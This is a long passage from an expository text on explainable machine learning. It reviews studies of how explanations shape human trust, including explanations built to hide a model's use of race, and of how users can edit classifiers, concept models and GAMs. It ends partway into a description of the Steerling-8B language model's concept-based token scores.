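In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had participants watch a system label 40 photographs as cats or dogs. One group saw only the labels. A second group also saw red boxes around features people use to tell the animals apart, such as ears, snouts and paws. For a third group, the boxes were around background trees or nondescript patches of fur. Within each group, the system was right 95 percent of the time for some participants and 70 percent for the rest. Participants then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the system would label each one correctly.

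Those who had seen the meaningless boxes significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, although it had been right just as often as for the other groups. The boxes contained no information about accuracy, because the researchers had simulated the system and drawn the boxes by hand. Outside the laboratory, this kind of distrust can be reasonable. A real classifier that recognises dogs by the trees behind them may well fail on a dog indoors. But these participants were judging more photographs of the same kind, and the 40 results they had watched were better evidence than the boxes. (The child-welfare screeners' distrust of a score that counted missing birth dates is ambiguous in the same way.)

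Panousis and Marcos found a similar pattern with real concept models. They showed 50 people 30 examples each. Each example listed the concepts a model had found in a bird photograph, with those supporting the predicted species in green and those opposing it in red. Participants rated whether the prediction was right based on the concepts alone, from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost sure it was right). Panousis and Marcos call the average rating "trust".

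| Source of the concept values | Mean trust | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on human labels | 0.789 | 0.703 to 0.875 |
| Vision-language model | −0.033 | −0.134 to 0.067 |

Across the eight models in the study, trust rose closely with the precision of the detected concepts (a correlation of 0.94). Its correlation with the accuracy of species predictions was −0.47, which is not statistically significant with so few models. People evidently trusted models whose concepts fitted the bird, but a model can name the right species from the wrong concepts. One of the paper's vision-language models identified 83.2 percent of the birds with a concept precision of 15 percent, while a trained predictor with a concept precision of 54 percent identified 77.5 percent. Someone who rejected the first model's labels because of its concepts would lose many correct answers,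 though they would be right not to accept its reasons.

Panousis and Marcos argue that trust follows Clarity, their measure combining precision, accuracy and sparsity (the share of concepts a prediction doesn't use). Clarity correlates with trust at 0.97, but precision alone correlates almost as strongly, and eight models are too few to tell which predicts trust better. Because the ratings were averaged by model, it is also unclear whether people rated a model's correct predictions higher than its errors. In the email and sparrow trials, where users reported their trust in the system as a whole, seeing concepts did not significantly change that trust on average.

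### Leaving out the features that people object to

If people judge a model by the features they see, a developer can win their trust by choosing what to show. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students who knew at least a little about bail decisions. US judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, and should refuse if the person is likely to flee or commit another crime. The researchers showed 47 students the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 released defendants and asked which ones a model should use or leave out. The students clearly wanted it to leave out race and gender, and most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

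Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that went against these wishes, a set of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted most. One rule classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky. The model was right in 83.3 percent of test cases. The researchers also produced three other sets of rules that imitated its predictions, as explanations. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the real rules or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

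| What students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and court record included | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100 percent | 9.1 percent |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3 percent | 70 percent |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9 percent | 10 percent |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2 percent | 88 percent |

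All four groups judged the same model. Their reasons confirmed that their answers depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, although the instructions had warned that these showed correlations, not causes. Each group had about ten students, so 9.1 percent is probably one person. One more "yes" among those who saw the real rules would therefore halve the paper's headline figure, that a misleading explanation made experts 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. Even so, the gap between about one student in ten and seven or more in ten is too large to dismiss.

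The third explanation was possible because the software searched for rules that did not use race or gender and matched the model's predictions as often as possible. As Rudin argued about COMPAS, this agreement (called fidelity) does not require the explanation to use the same features as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that always have the same value. If the model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the acceptable one, their predictions agree in every case.

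Features in real data rarely match perfectly, so the paper also gives a condition under which a misleading explanation must exist:

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

L(E, B) is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model B. ε_R is how often the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with B, and ε_A is the extra disagreement from explaining that second model in acceptable terms. ε₊ is the most disagreement users will tolerate. If the first three quantities are 1, 2 and 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent. Users who accept explanations that match the model 94 percent of the time can then receive one that hides the model's use of race.

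### Whether a readable model prevents this

The students who saw the real rules were in effect looking at an intrinsically interpretable model, and nearly all of them rejected it. A developer who shows users the full calculation of such a model can't hide its use of race, but can remove race and let other features take its place.

Of 1,000 hypothetical defendants, half belong to racial group A and half to racial group B. In group A, 95 percent live in the north of the city, and in group B, 95 percent live in the south.

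| Rule | Flagged as risky in group A | Flagged as risky in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone in group A | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Flag everyone who lives in the north | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 |

The second rule explains the first with 95 percent fidelity but is wrong about what the model uses. If the second rule is itself used as the model, it is fully transparent but still treats the two groups almost as differently as the first rule does.

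A judge who knows the city would probably see the problem with a rule about addresses. The problem is much harder to see when it comes from several features combined. The third explanation in the bail study used home ownership and having children, among other features, and someone could defend each as a sign of a settled life. A GAM might have a modest curve for each feature, and no single curve would show how well their sum separates the two groups. To find out, an auditor would have to count the people flagged in each group, which is also possible with a black box.

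Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the six students who were not in the main experiment explore the bail model with software that answered questions such as how the model made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. A readable calculation therefore prevents a false account of which features the model uses and gives the reader a chance to notice features that stand in for others. To learn whether the model treats groups differently, the reader still needs its results for each group.

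### Adding features that make no difference

Showing users acceptable features that the model ignores can also increase their trust. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its accuracy is 93.7 percent, while a rule that everyone passes would score 94.8 percent.

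The researchers asked 83 people to judge eight candidates with the model's help. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model. One group saw only this, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and the real exam results of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

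People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups, and accepted more of its errors. They also gave it an average trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 from those with the smallest display. In the group with the smallest display, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either other group, but nobody in any group worked out the model's rule.

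The actual rule would fit on one line, and seeing it would presumably have ended most people's trust, though no group in the study saw it. People could make the same mistake with an honest display of a readable model. If the hospital prints a patient's full record beside the four-feature score, a nurse may assume that the score uses all of it.

### Other influences on trust

In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. The respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, though they still wanted explanations. They trusted AI more with administrative tasks than with direct clinical decisions. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting by email may have attracted people already interested in AI, and that most of the sample came from one Spanish region,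 Navarra.

Familiarity may matter too. *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence* reports a survey of 165 Spanish health professionals and students, who responded to four clinical scenarios. Most described their familiarity with the technology as low or moderate, and the paper concludes that greater familiarity is essential for building trust. A single survey can't establish that, because people who already trust AI may use it more. Both surveys also rely on people's own accounts of what would affect their trust. If asked, the bar exam participants might well have said that fairness mattered more to them than charts.

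Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether telling people about a model's limits helps. They recruited 418 adults in the UK to judge 15 predictions about skin cancer. Everyone used the same display, with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. The five groups differed only in their introduction. The first saw no examples, the second saw confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's prediction.

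This warning affected only people's case-by-case trust ratings, and not consistently. In three of six analyses, it significantly changed the gap between those ratings and the model's measured performance, compared with the group that saw no examples. It had no significant effect on a 30-item trust questionnaire at the end, once the researchers accounted for differences such as people's general willingness to trust AI. Seeing confident or unconfident examples made no difference to trust, and people's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

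The researchers also gave each participant one of five sets of cases, in which the model performed better or worse. They conclude that the set mattered much more than the introduction, because on average it explained 30.6 percent of the variation in the distance between people's trust and the model's performance, while the introduction added 3.2 percent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, they would be 20 points off when the model was right in 50 percent of their cases and 10 points off when it was right in 80 percent. The set of cases would explain this difference even though nobody had learned anything from it. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide. The sets explained 6.4 percent of the variation in these ratings and the introduction added 5.4 percent, so the two influences were about equally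 modest.

### A measure of biased trust

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose a measure that needs no questionnaire. They first calculate how much information a person's answers carry about the model's predictions, divided by the average time per answer. They then do the same for the true answers. The trust coefficient is the ratio of the two:

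T = [I(person, model) / t] / [I(person, truth) / t]

I is mutual information, used earlier to measure leakage, and t is time. According to the paper, a coefficient above 1 means that people rely too much on the model's predictions. The paper also presents including time as an advantage, because people who hesitate over a doubtful prediction should get a lower score. But if both rates come from the same answers, t is the same in both and cancels out.

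Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 film reviews correctly. Half the reviews are positive and half are negative, and the model's errors are split evenly between the two. If a person agrees with the model on a share p of the reviews, and the disagreements are also split evenly, the person's answers give 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about the model's answers. If p is instead the share of reviews the person gets right, the same formula gives the information about the correct answers.

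| Person | Agrees with the model | Is right | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every prediction | 100 | 90 | 1 / 0.53 = 1.88 |
| Works alone, with errors unrelated to the model's | 74 | 80 | 0.17 / 0.28 = 0.62 |
| Always right | 90 | 100 | 0.53 / 1 = 0.53 |

The person who works alone has a coefficient of 0.62, so 1 is not a neutral value. The coefficient also doesn't distinguish harmful copying from useful copying. The person in the second row would get ten more reviews right by copying the model, but would then have a coefficient of 1.88.

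Schmidt and Biessmann asked online workers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some workers saw three highlighted words that had influenced a model's prediction, but they did not see the prediction and were not told there was a model. One group saw words chosen by LIME, and another saw words chosen by COVAR, a simpler method that picks words tending to occur with the predicted answer across all reviews.

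| Highlighted words | Reviews classified correctly | Time per review | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 percent | 8.9 seconds | 0.713 |
| Chosen by LIME | 81.7 percent | 7.2 seconds | 0.961 |
| Chosen by COVAR | 84.5 percent | 6.7 seconds | 1.215 |

Compared with the group that saw no highlights, both COVAR and LIME made people more accurate and moved their answers towards the model's predictions, but the paper concludes that only COVAR led people to overtrust the model. In a second task, sorting books into nine categories, the coefficient stayed between 0.946 and 0.959 in all three groups.

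The name "trust coefficient" is also misleading, because people can't trust a model they don't know exists. The coefficient measures something closer to reliance. It is most useful when considered alongside accuracy to compare groups that did the same task with different displays.

### How to tell earned trust from unearned trust

A team that wants to know whether its display earns users' trust can combine the strengths of these experiments:

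1. Establish how much trust the model deserves. The team should measure its accuracy on new cases, separately for each group of people it affects, and compare it with a trivial rule. Either check would have exposed the bar exam model.
2. Compare the display with the calculation. For a readable model, this means checking that users can tell which of the facts on the screen the model uses. For a black box, the team can change one feature, such as race, and see whether the prediction changes. This test finds direct use of race, while the group results from the first step help to find stand-ins.
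3. Test a good model and a bad one, with the same kinds of display. Randomly chosen groups should see the predictions alone, the predictions with the real features, or the predictions with a dummy display of correct but irrelevant facts. If the dummy raises trust as much as the real features do, people are not responding to what the features reveal about the model.
4. Ask for a trust rating on each case before revealing the right answer, and record the person's decision as well. Participants should first give their own answer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that showing explanations before people had formed their own assessment made them rely more on the AI. Clinicians in that study did best with the prediction alone, another reason to include a group without explanations.

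The team can then compare trust in the model's correct predictions with trust in its errors. These invented ratings, from 0 to 100, are for a model that detects fraudulent emails:

| Display | Trust when the model is right | Trust when it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| With display A | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| With display B | 70 | 45 | 25 |

Display A produces the highest trust, but it raises trust by 15 points whether the model is right or wrong, so the increase is unwarranted. Display B raises trust by 10 points when the model is right and lowers it by 10 when the model is wrong. Display A would probably score higher on a single questionnaire at the end, especially if the model is usually right. The test also needs far more model errors than the two each participant saw in the email and sparrow trials.

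## Letting users correct and adjust the model

A nurse who has good reason to distrust a prediction can ignore it, but the model will make the same mistake with the next similar patient. If she can read the model, she may also be able to change it. The more predictions the change will affect, the more she needs to know before making it.

### Four kinds of control

| What the user does | What it affects | What the user needs to know |
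|---|---|---|
| Overrides an output | One decision | Something about this case that the model lacks or has wrong |
| Corrects a concept | One prediction | Whether the concept is really present |
| Removes or reweights a feature | Every later prediction | Whether the feature's effect will hold wherever people use the model |
| Chooses among equally accurate models | Every later prediction | How the models differ, and which differences matter in practice |

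A nurse who sees an infected wound can override a model's score without understanding how the model works. She only has to look at the image to correct a concept, but the correction improves the model's answer only if the model uses the concept sensibly. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding one concept to a model's description of each image raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes it most often got wrong. The paper calls this "human intervention", but the added concepts came from the correct answers. When Furby and colleagues had people make the corrections, the model's answers mostly did not improve.

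Changing a feature for all patients requires a judgement about people the nurse has never met. She was right to discount her patient's admission for a planned cataract operation, but dropping hospital admissions from the score for that reason would remove a useful warning sign for everyone else.

### Telling a classifier which words matter

People usually teach a personal classifier, such as a junk-mail filter, by labelling examples. If someone moves Bob's message about hockey to the "sports" folder, the move doesn't show whether the reason was Bob or hockey. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tests an alternative called explanatory debugging, in which the software shows the reasons for each prediction and the user corrects those reasons directly.

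Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders using a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence. It estimates how common a word is within each topic:

Pr(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is how often the word occurs in messages labelled with that topic. p is the number of imaginary occurrences added to F, normally one, so that a word missing from the labelled messages doesn't get a probability of zero. The sums cover all the words the classifier uses.

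Suppose a program that sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each folder. The program adds a number p, initially 1, to each word's count in each folder. "Goalie" occurs three times under hockey and never under baseball, so its probabilities are 4/50 and 1/50, and each "goalie" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 4. If the user drags the word's bar up and raises its p for hockey from 1 to 7, the hockey probability becomes 10/56 and the multiplier rises to about 9. The program adjusts p as the user labels more messages, so the new labels don't outweigh the correction.

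The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that had learned from only ten messages about hockey and baseball. All of them could label up to 1,185 more messages, and 40 also saw explanations and could add, remove and reweight words.

| | Labels only | Words and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score, using the selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
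| F1 score, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of the user's mental model, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision with recall, the share of messages on a topic that the classifier finds. People who could edit words made better classifiers with fewer actions. But once the researchers let classifiers from people who had labelled nearly four times as many messages use every word, those classifiers were the best. Editing words is therefore most useful when examples are scarce or labelling is slow. Being able to edit may also have distracted people from labelling, since three of the 40 labelled no messages.

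The mental-model result is weaker than it looks. Participants had to say why a classifier would put each of 12 short messages in a particular folder, and the editing group could see a chart of its important words during the test. Their advantage came mostly from words with no obvious link to the topic, which they could look up on the chart. The other influence on predictions was the number of messages in each folder. EluciDebug had explained this, but the editing group averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it.

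Ribeiro and his co-authors tested word removal on a classifier trained on misleading data. It distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly by using email headers and authors' names. It classified 94.0 percent of test posts correctly, but only 57.3 percent of web pages on the same subjects. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words and trained a new version, which scored 88.6 percent on the posts and 69.0 percent on the web pages.

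The researchers then asked online workers without machine-learning expertise to do the cleaning. Ten workers each read explanations of ten posts and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker. Five new workers cleaned each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work on average, and the final classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The workers saw LIME explanations of a black-box classifier, so users can sometimes make useful corrections without seeing the model's own calculation. But the researchers could see the improvement only because they tested on web pages. The test posts contained the same giveaway headers as the training posts, so the improved classifiers would have looked worse on the ordinary test.

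### Pruning concepts

In a concept model, a user can set a concept's weight to zero for one label, which changes every later prediction of that label. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) call this pruning in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained models on photographs with misleading cues, such as a cat in every photograph of a keyboard, then tested them on photographs of keyboards without cats.

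Pruning can leave a label with too little total weight to compete with other labels, so the researchers also tried scaling up the remaining weights. If they removed "cat" from the concepts for "keyboard", and "cat" had a weight of 2 while the other concepts' weights added up to 4, they would multiply each remaining weight by 1 + 2/4, or 1.5. When they knew which concept to remove, pruning alone raised average accuracy from 65.6 to 68.6 percent, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0 percent.

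In a test of whether people could identify the misleading concepts themselves, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers viewed the ten most heavily weighted concepts in each of nine such models. They saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per model and took about 34 seconds.

| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0 percent |
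| Random pruning | 60.4 percent |
| Pruning by participants | 71.9 percent |
| Pruning chosen with the help of test results | 74.0 percent |
| Retraining on photographs from the new setting | 82.4 percent |

All 30 participants raised the average accuracy of the nine models, though only eight participants improved every model. These figures cover only the class with the misleading companion, so they don't show whether accuracy fell on other classes. The task also suited human judgement unusually well, because anyone knows that a cat is not part of a keyboard. Few people could say as confidently which signs of a skin disease a model should ignore.

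The researchers also tested a version with an extra, unnamed component that corrects the concept model's errors. When they pruned the known culprit and rescaled the weights, this version improved by about 6 percentage points, compared with 9 for the plain model. Information about the cat could survive in the unnamed part, where nobody could remove it. (With participants doing the pruning, the two versions gained almost equally.)

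### Profiles that users can edit

Recommenders are a promising place for user control because people know their own interests. Furby and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mysore and others in which a system recommended documents using a profile of concepts, some supplied by the user and some generated automatically. Recommendations became 20 to 47 percent more accurate after participants edited the concept values. The study compared edited profiles with unedited ones, so it doesn't show whether editing works better than, say, spending the same time rating documents. *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) describes a similar test of editable profiles in a search engine, in which two computer scientists worked through 45 queries. The test did not examine users' trust.

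An edit to a profile is useful only if the recommender acts on it and doesn't later undo it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles this on Instagram and Facebook. The system infers interests from a person's activity and displays some of them in plain words. It stores the person's additions and removals separately and gives them precedence when it updates its inferences. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5 percent of the displayed interests as accurate.

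Guo and colleagues also tested what happens after someone adds an interest. They switched off parts of the system one after another for randomly chosen groups of users, and measured the share of new interests that led to a matching video the same day. Switching off the search for matching videos lowered that share by 13.7 percentage points, and removing their reserved places near the top lowered it by 11.1. Without these parts, a profile could look editable but have much less effect on what people see. The measurements are Meta's own, and they don't show whether users enjoyed the matching videos.

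### Redrawing a curve

Editing a GAM used to require writing code. GAM Changer, which Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present, lets a user select part of a shape function with the mouse and change it. The main tools do the following:

- draw a straight line between the two ends of the selected part;
- set the whole part to the height at its left or right end, or to its average;
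- make the part only rise or only fall, changing it as little as possible;
- set the part to zero, so that it no longer affects the prediction.

The third tool weights each step of the curve by its number of patients. If three steps have the same number of patients and heights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the smallest change that keeps the curve from falling sets the last two to 0.4.

A doctor on the team used the program on a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The doctor suspected that colleagues had delayed treatment while waiting to see whether medicine brought the fever down, so the doctor flattened the dip. The doctor also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, where most readings were probably errors,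 because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk for patients over 100 had dropped to the level of people about 30 years younger. The team raised it and also removed the effect of asthma. The age edit reduced accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients by only 0.04 percentage points, but just 28 of those patients were in the edited range, and two of them now had a wrong prediction. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

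### One edit, worked through

Suppose the hospital's readmission GAM adds 0.5 to the log-odds for patients in their late eighties but subtracts 0.2 for those aged 90 and over. The nurse thinks the drop makes no sense and flattens the curve by setting the older group's contribution to 0.5 as well.

A 92-year-old who lives alone and has had two recent admissions previously had a total of

−2.2 − 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −1.5

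or a risk of 18 percent. The edit adds 0.7, so the total becomes −0.8 and the risk 31 percent, which is above the 20 percent threshold for a visit. The same patient without recent admissions would go from 8 to 14 percent and still get no visit.

The hospital next applies both versions of the model to 5,000 past patients. Two hundred were aged 90 or over, and the edit moves 60 of them above the threshold. Ten of those 60 (17 percent) came back within 30 days, so the extra visits look slightly less worthwhile than the hospital requires. The nurse should check who these patients are before rejecting the edit.

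GAM Changer helps with this by comparing the affected patients with everyone else on each feature. It squares the differences in the shares, adds them up and takes the square root. If 60 percent of the patients over 90 live in care homes, compared with 5 percent of all patients, the distance is √(0.55² + 0.55²) = 0.78. If 60 percent are women, compared with 52 percent overall, it is only 0.11. The care-home feature goes to the top of the list, and the nurse splits the results accordingly:

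| Patients aged 90 and over | Total | Newly above the threshold | Of those, came back within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their own homes | 80 | 24 | 8 (33 percent) |
| In care homes | 120 | 36 | 2 (6 percent) |

The edit is right for people in their own homes but wrong for care-home residents, perhaps because care-home staff treat problems that would send other people back to hospital. Overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed this difference. It would be better to add care-home residence as a feature and retrain the model. If a visit to someone who would have stayed well counts as an error, the edit lowers accuracy even among people in their own homes, because it corrects eight decisions and makes 16 wrong. But the hospital considers a visit worthwhile at a 20 percent risk, and a third of these patients came back. If the number of visits is fixed, the nurse also has to check which younger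 patients would lose theirs.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Many models can fit the same data about equally well. Rudin calls these models a Rashomon set and argues that a large one probably contains an interpretable model. A team can search the set for a model whose curves also make sense to experts. One of seven data scientists who tested GAM Changer already did this by training models with different settings and keeping the accurate ones that showed the expected trends. This participant thought retraining was more "objective" than drawing a curve by hand.

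That is only partly true. Someone who trains 50 models and keeps the one that fits his beliefs has also used those beliefs to select the result. Choosing among models also can't remove a pattern that every accurate model learns, and every accurate model trained on the pneumonia data would probably learn the asthma pattern. Choosing works best when the data don't settle a question, such as which of two closely related features should get the weight.

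Ribeiro and his co-authors simulated a choice between models that looked equally good. They added ten artificial features that helped predict the answer in the training and validation data but not in the final test. They then paired models whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. Simulated users, programmed to distrust the artificial features, picked the better model more often with LIME's explanations than with a simpler method's. In a separate experiment, online workers read explanations of a few posts and mostly preferred the cleaned newsgroup classifier to the original, although the original had scored higher on the ordinary test.

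People comparing two models can save time by focusing on the cases where the models disagree. Two models that are each right about 80 of 100 patients can give different yes-or-no answers for as many as 40 of them. A nurse would learn more from reviewing those patients than the rest, if she knows something about them that the models don't use.

### Does control improve accuracy or only acceptance?

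In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Wang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that control increases trust and helps people and models perform better together.

Letting users adjust a model can improve decisions even if the adjustments make the model less accurate, because more people may use it. Suppose nurses are right about 70 percent of patients on their own, the model is right about 80 percent, and the model with the nurses' adjustments is right about 78 percent. If 40 of 100 nurses would use a fixed model and 80 would use an adjustable one, with the rest relying on their own judgment, average accuracy is 74 percent with the fixed model and 76.4 percent with the adjustable one. But if the model were worse than the nurses, greater use would make decisions worse,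 so willingness to use a model is not evidence that control has improved it.

Letting users correct a model doesn't always increase their trust in it. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) cites a 2020 finding by Honeycutt and others that giving feedback could lower people's trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the feedback had improved the system. Perhaps looking for mistakes to correct makes people notice more of them.

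The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Removing words, pruning concepts and editing profiles all helped. But Furby and colleagues cite an image-labelling study in which people who could choose which parts of the image the model used were right 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.6 percent for people who saw fixed predictions. The successful changes probably worked because users knew something the training data did not contain, such as their own tastes or that a cat is irrelevant to identifying a keyboard. A user who has only the same photograph as the model and is no better at labelling it has little to add.

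The GAM Changer study did not measure whether data scientists' edits to a model's curves improved its predictions. All seven participants gave the program the highest possible rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the online forum of a GAM software library, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most.

### How edits go wrong

**Effects that move to another feature.** If the hospital removes "lives alone" and retrains the model, a related feature such as "no transport" may take over much of its effect, as wheezing might take over the effect of asthma. Editing the curve without retraining avoids this shift, but leaves whatever effect "no transport" already had. A team can compare all the curves before and after retraining and investigate any that changed. It should also test the model on cases where the two features don't occur together, as in the tests with keyboards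 but no cats.

In written profiles, too, editing one preference can change others. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), two language models compared fashion shoppers' profiles before and after a colour or category was added or removed. Each judged that at least 98 percent of the edits left the other preferences unchanged. The check covered only the profiles' wording, so a team would still need to compare recommendations before and after an edit.

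Users who can edit a model can also build their prejudices into it. One participant in the GAM Changer study warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Even well-meaning experts disagree about which edits to make. The study's loan model gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt, and one suggested task was to raise those scores. Five of the seven data scientists thought the original pattern made sense, perhaps because these applicants had little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable about changing them without asking a finance expert.

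GAM Changer records every edit and lets the user add a reason, so a reviewer can check both. The reviewer should ask whether the reason is a factual claim or a value judgement. The reviewer can test a claim such as "These applicants repay as often as others" against repayment records. "We should not penalise people for having no debt" is a policy, and the lender has to decide who may set it and what downsides are acceptable. In both cases, the reviewer also needs the results for each affected group.

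**Updates that break what users have learned.** *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* argues that a more accurate update can make a team perform worse if it introduces errors where users have learned to trust the model. One measure of compatibility is

(cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose the old model is right about 80 of 100 patients. The nurse has learned to recognise the other 20 and judges 15 of them correctly herself, so together they get 95 right. An update is right about 85 patients, but only 72 of them are among the original 80, so its compatibility is 72/80, or 90 percent. If she still overrides the model only on the original 20, the team gets 72 + 15 = 87 right, although the model has improved.

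The paper proposes penalizing new errors during retraining, which may sacrifice some accuracy to protect what users have learned. A team should also tell users which kinds of cases now get different predictions. EluciDebug does this on a small scale by marking every message whose predicted folder changed after the user's last action. In a hospital, one person may edit a curve that fifty people use, and the other 49 need the same information before their next shift.

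## Using named concepts to explain and steer language models

The models that users adjusted in these studies mostly gave one answer per case, such as a risk or a folder for a message. A language model writes whole replies by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from about 100,000 possibilities, so a reply of 200 tokens contains 200 predictions to explain. It also needs more concepts. Six were enough for the email model because it only had to separate fraud from legitimate mail, but a model that may have to write about leases, sonnets or kidney disease needs thousands.

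Steerling-8B, a language model with roughly eight billion learned numbers that Guide Labs released in February 2026, is meant to provide those explanations from inside the model. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, human-understandable concepts and its training data. The company's later technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how it works.

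### Labelling a trillion tokens

There was too much training text to label by hand, so Guide Labs had an existing language model, Mistral Small, write short tags for 44 million passages. Software grouped the 14 million different tags into clusters, and Mistral Small named each coherent cluster. After merging near-duplicates, the team had about 33,600 subjects. It added about 130 labels for tone, mentions of demographic groups and matters relevant to AI safety, for a total of 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labeled 11 billion passages with these concepts.

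The labels are approximate. On new passages, Mistral rated the smaller model's labels from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), and the average was 2.94.

Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a particular label, and judged that the words formed a recognisable concept 55 percent of the time. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing their source. Mistral's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts. Mistral's names therefore seem to suit the labelled passages. But the words came from those passages and not from Steerling, so the study can't show whether Steerling uses a concept in the way its name suggests.

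A label also applies to a whole passage, without marking the words that express the concept. During training, Steerling gives every token a value from 0 to 1 for each concept, and the software combines the values:

value for the passage = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

If three tokens have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "tenant-landlord legal relations", the passage's value is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training penalises the difference between this value and the passage's label. One token with a high value is enough to bring the passage's value close to a label of 1.

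### How a token gets its score

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of up to 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, whereas most language models generate text from left to right. For each blank, a neural network with 32 layers produces h, a list of 4,096 numbers that people can't interpret. As in other language models, each possible token y gets the score h · W_y, where W_y is a list of numbers learned for that token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

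Steerling differs in dividing h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the value of known concept i, and Kᵢ is a list of 4,096 numbers that represents it. The uⱼ and Uⱼ do the same for 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Multiplying each part by W_y gives

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

so the contribution of known concept i to token y is kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y).

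Suppose the model has to complete "My landlord refuses to return my", and the only candidates are "deposit" and "calls". With invented numbers, the sums might look like this:

| Part | Value | Effect on "deposit" per unit | Contribution | Effect on "calls" per unit | Contribution |
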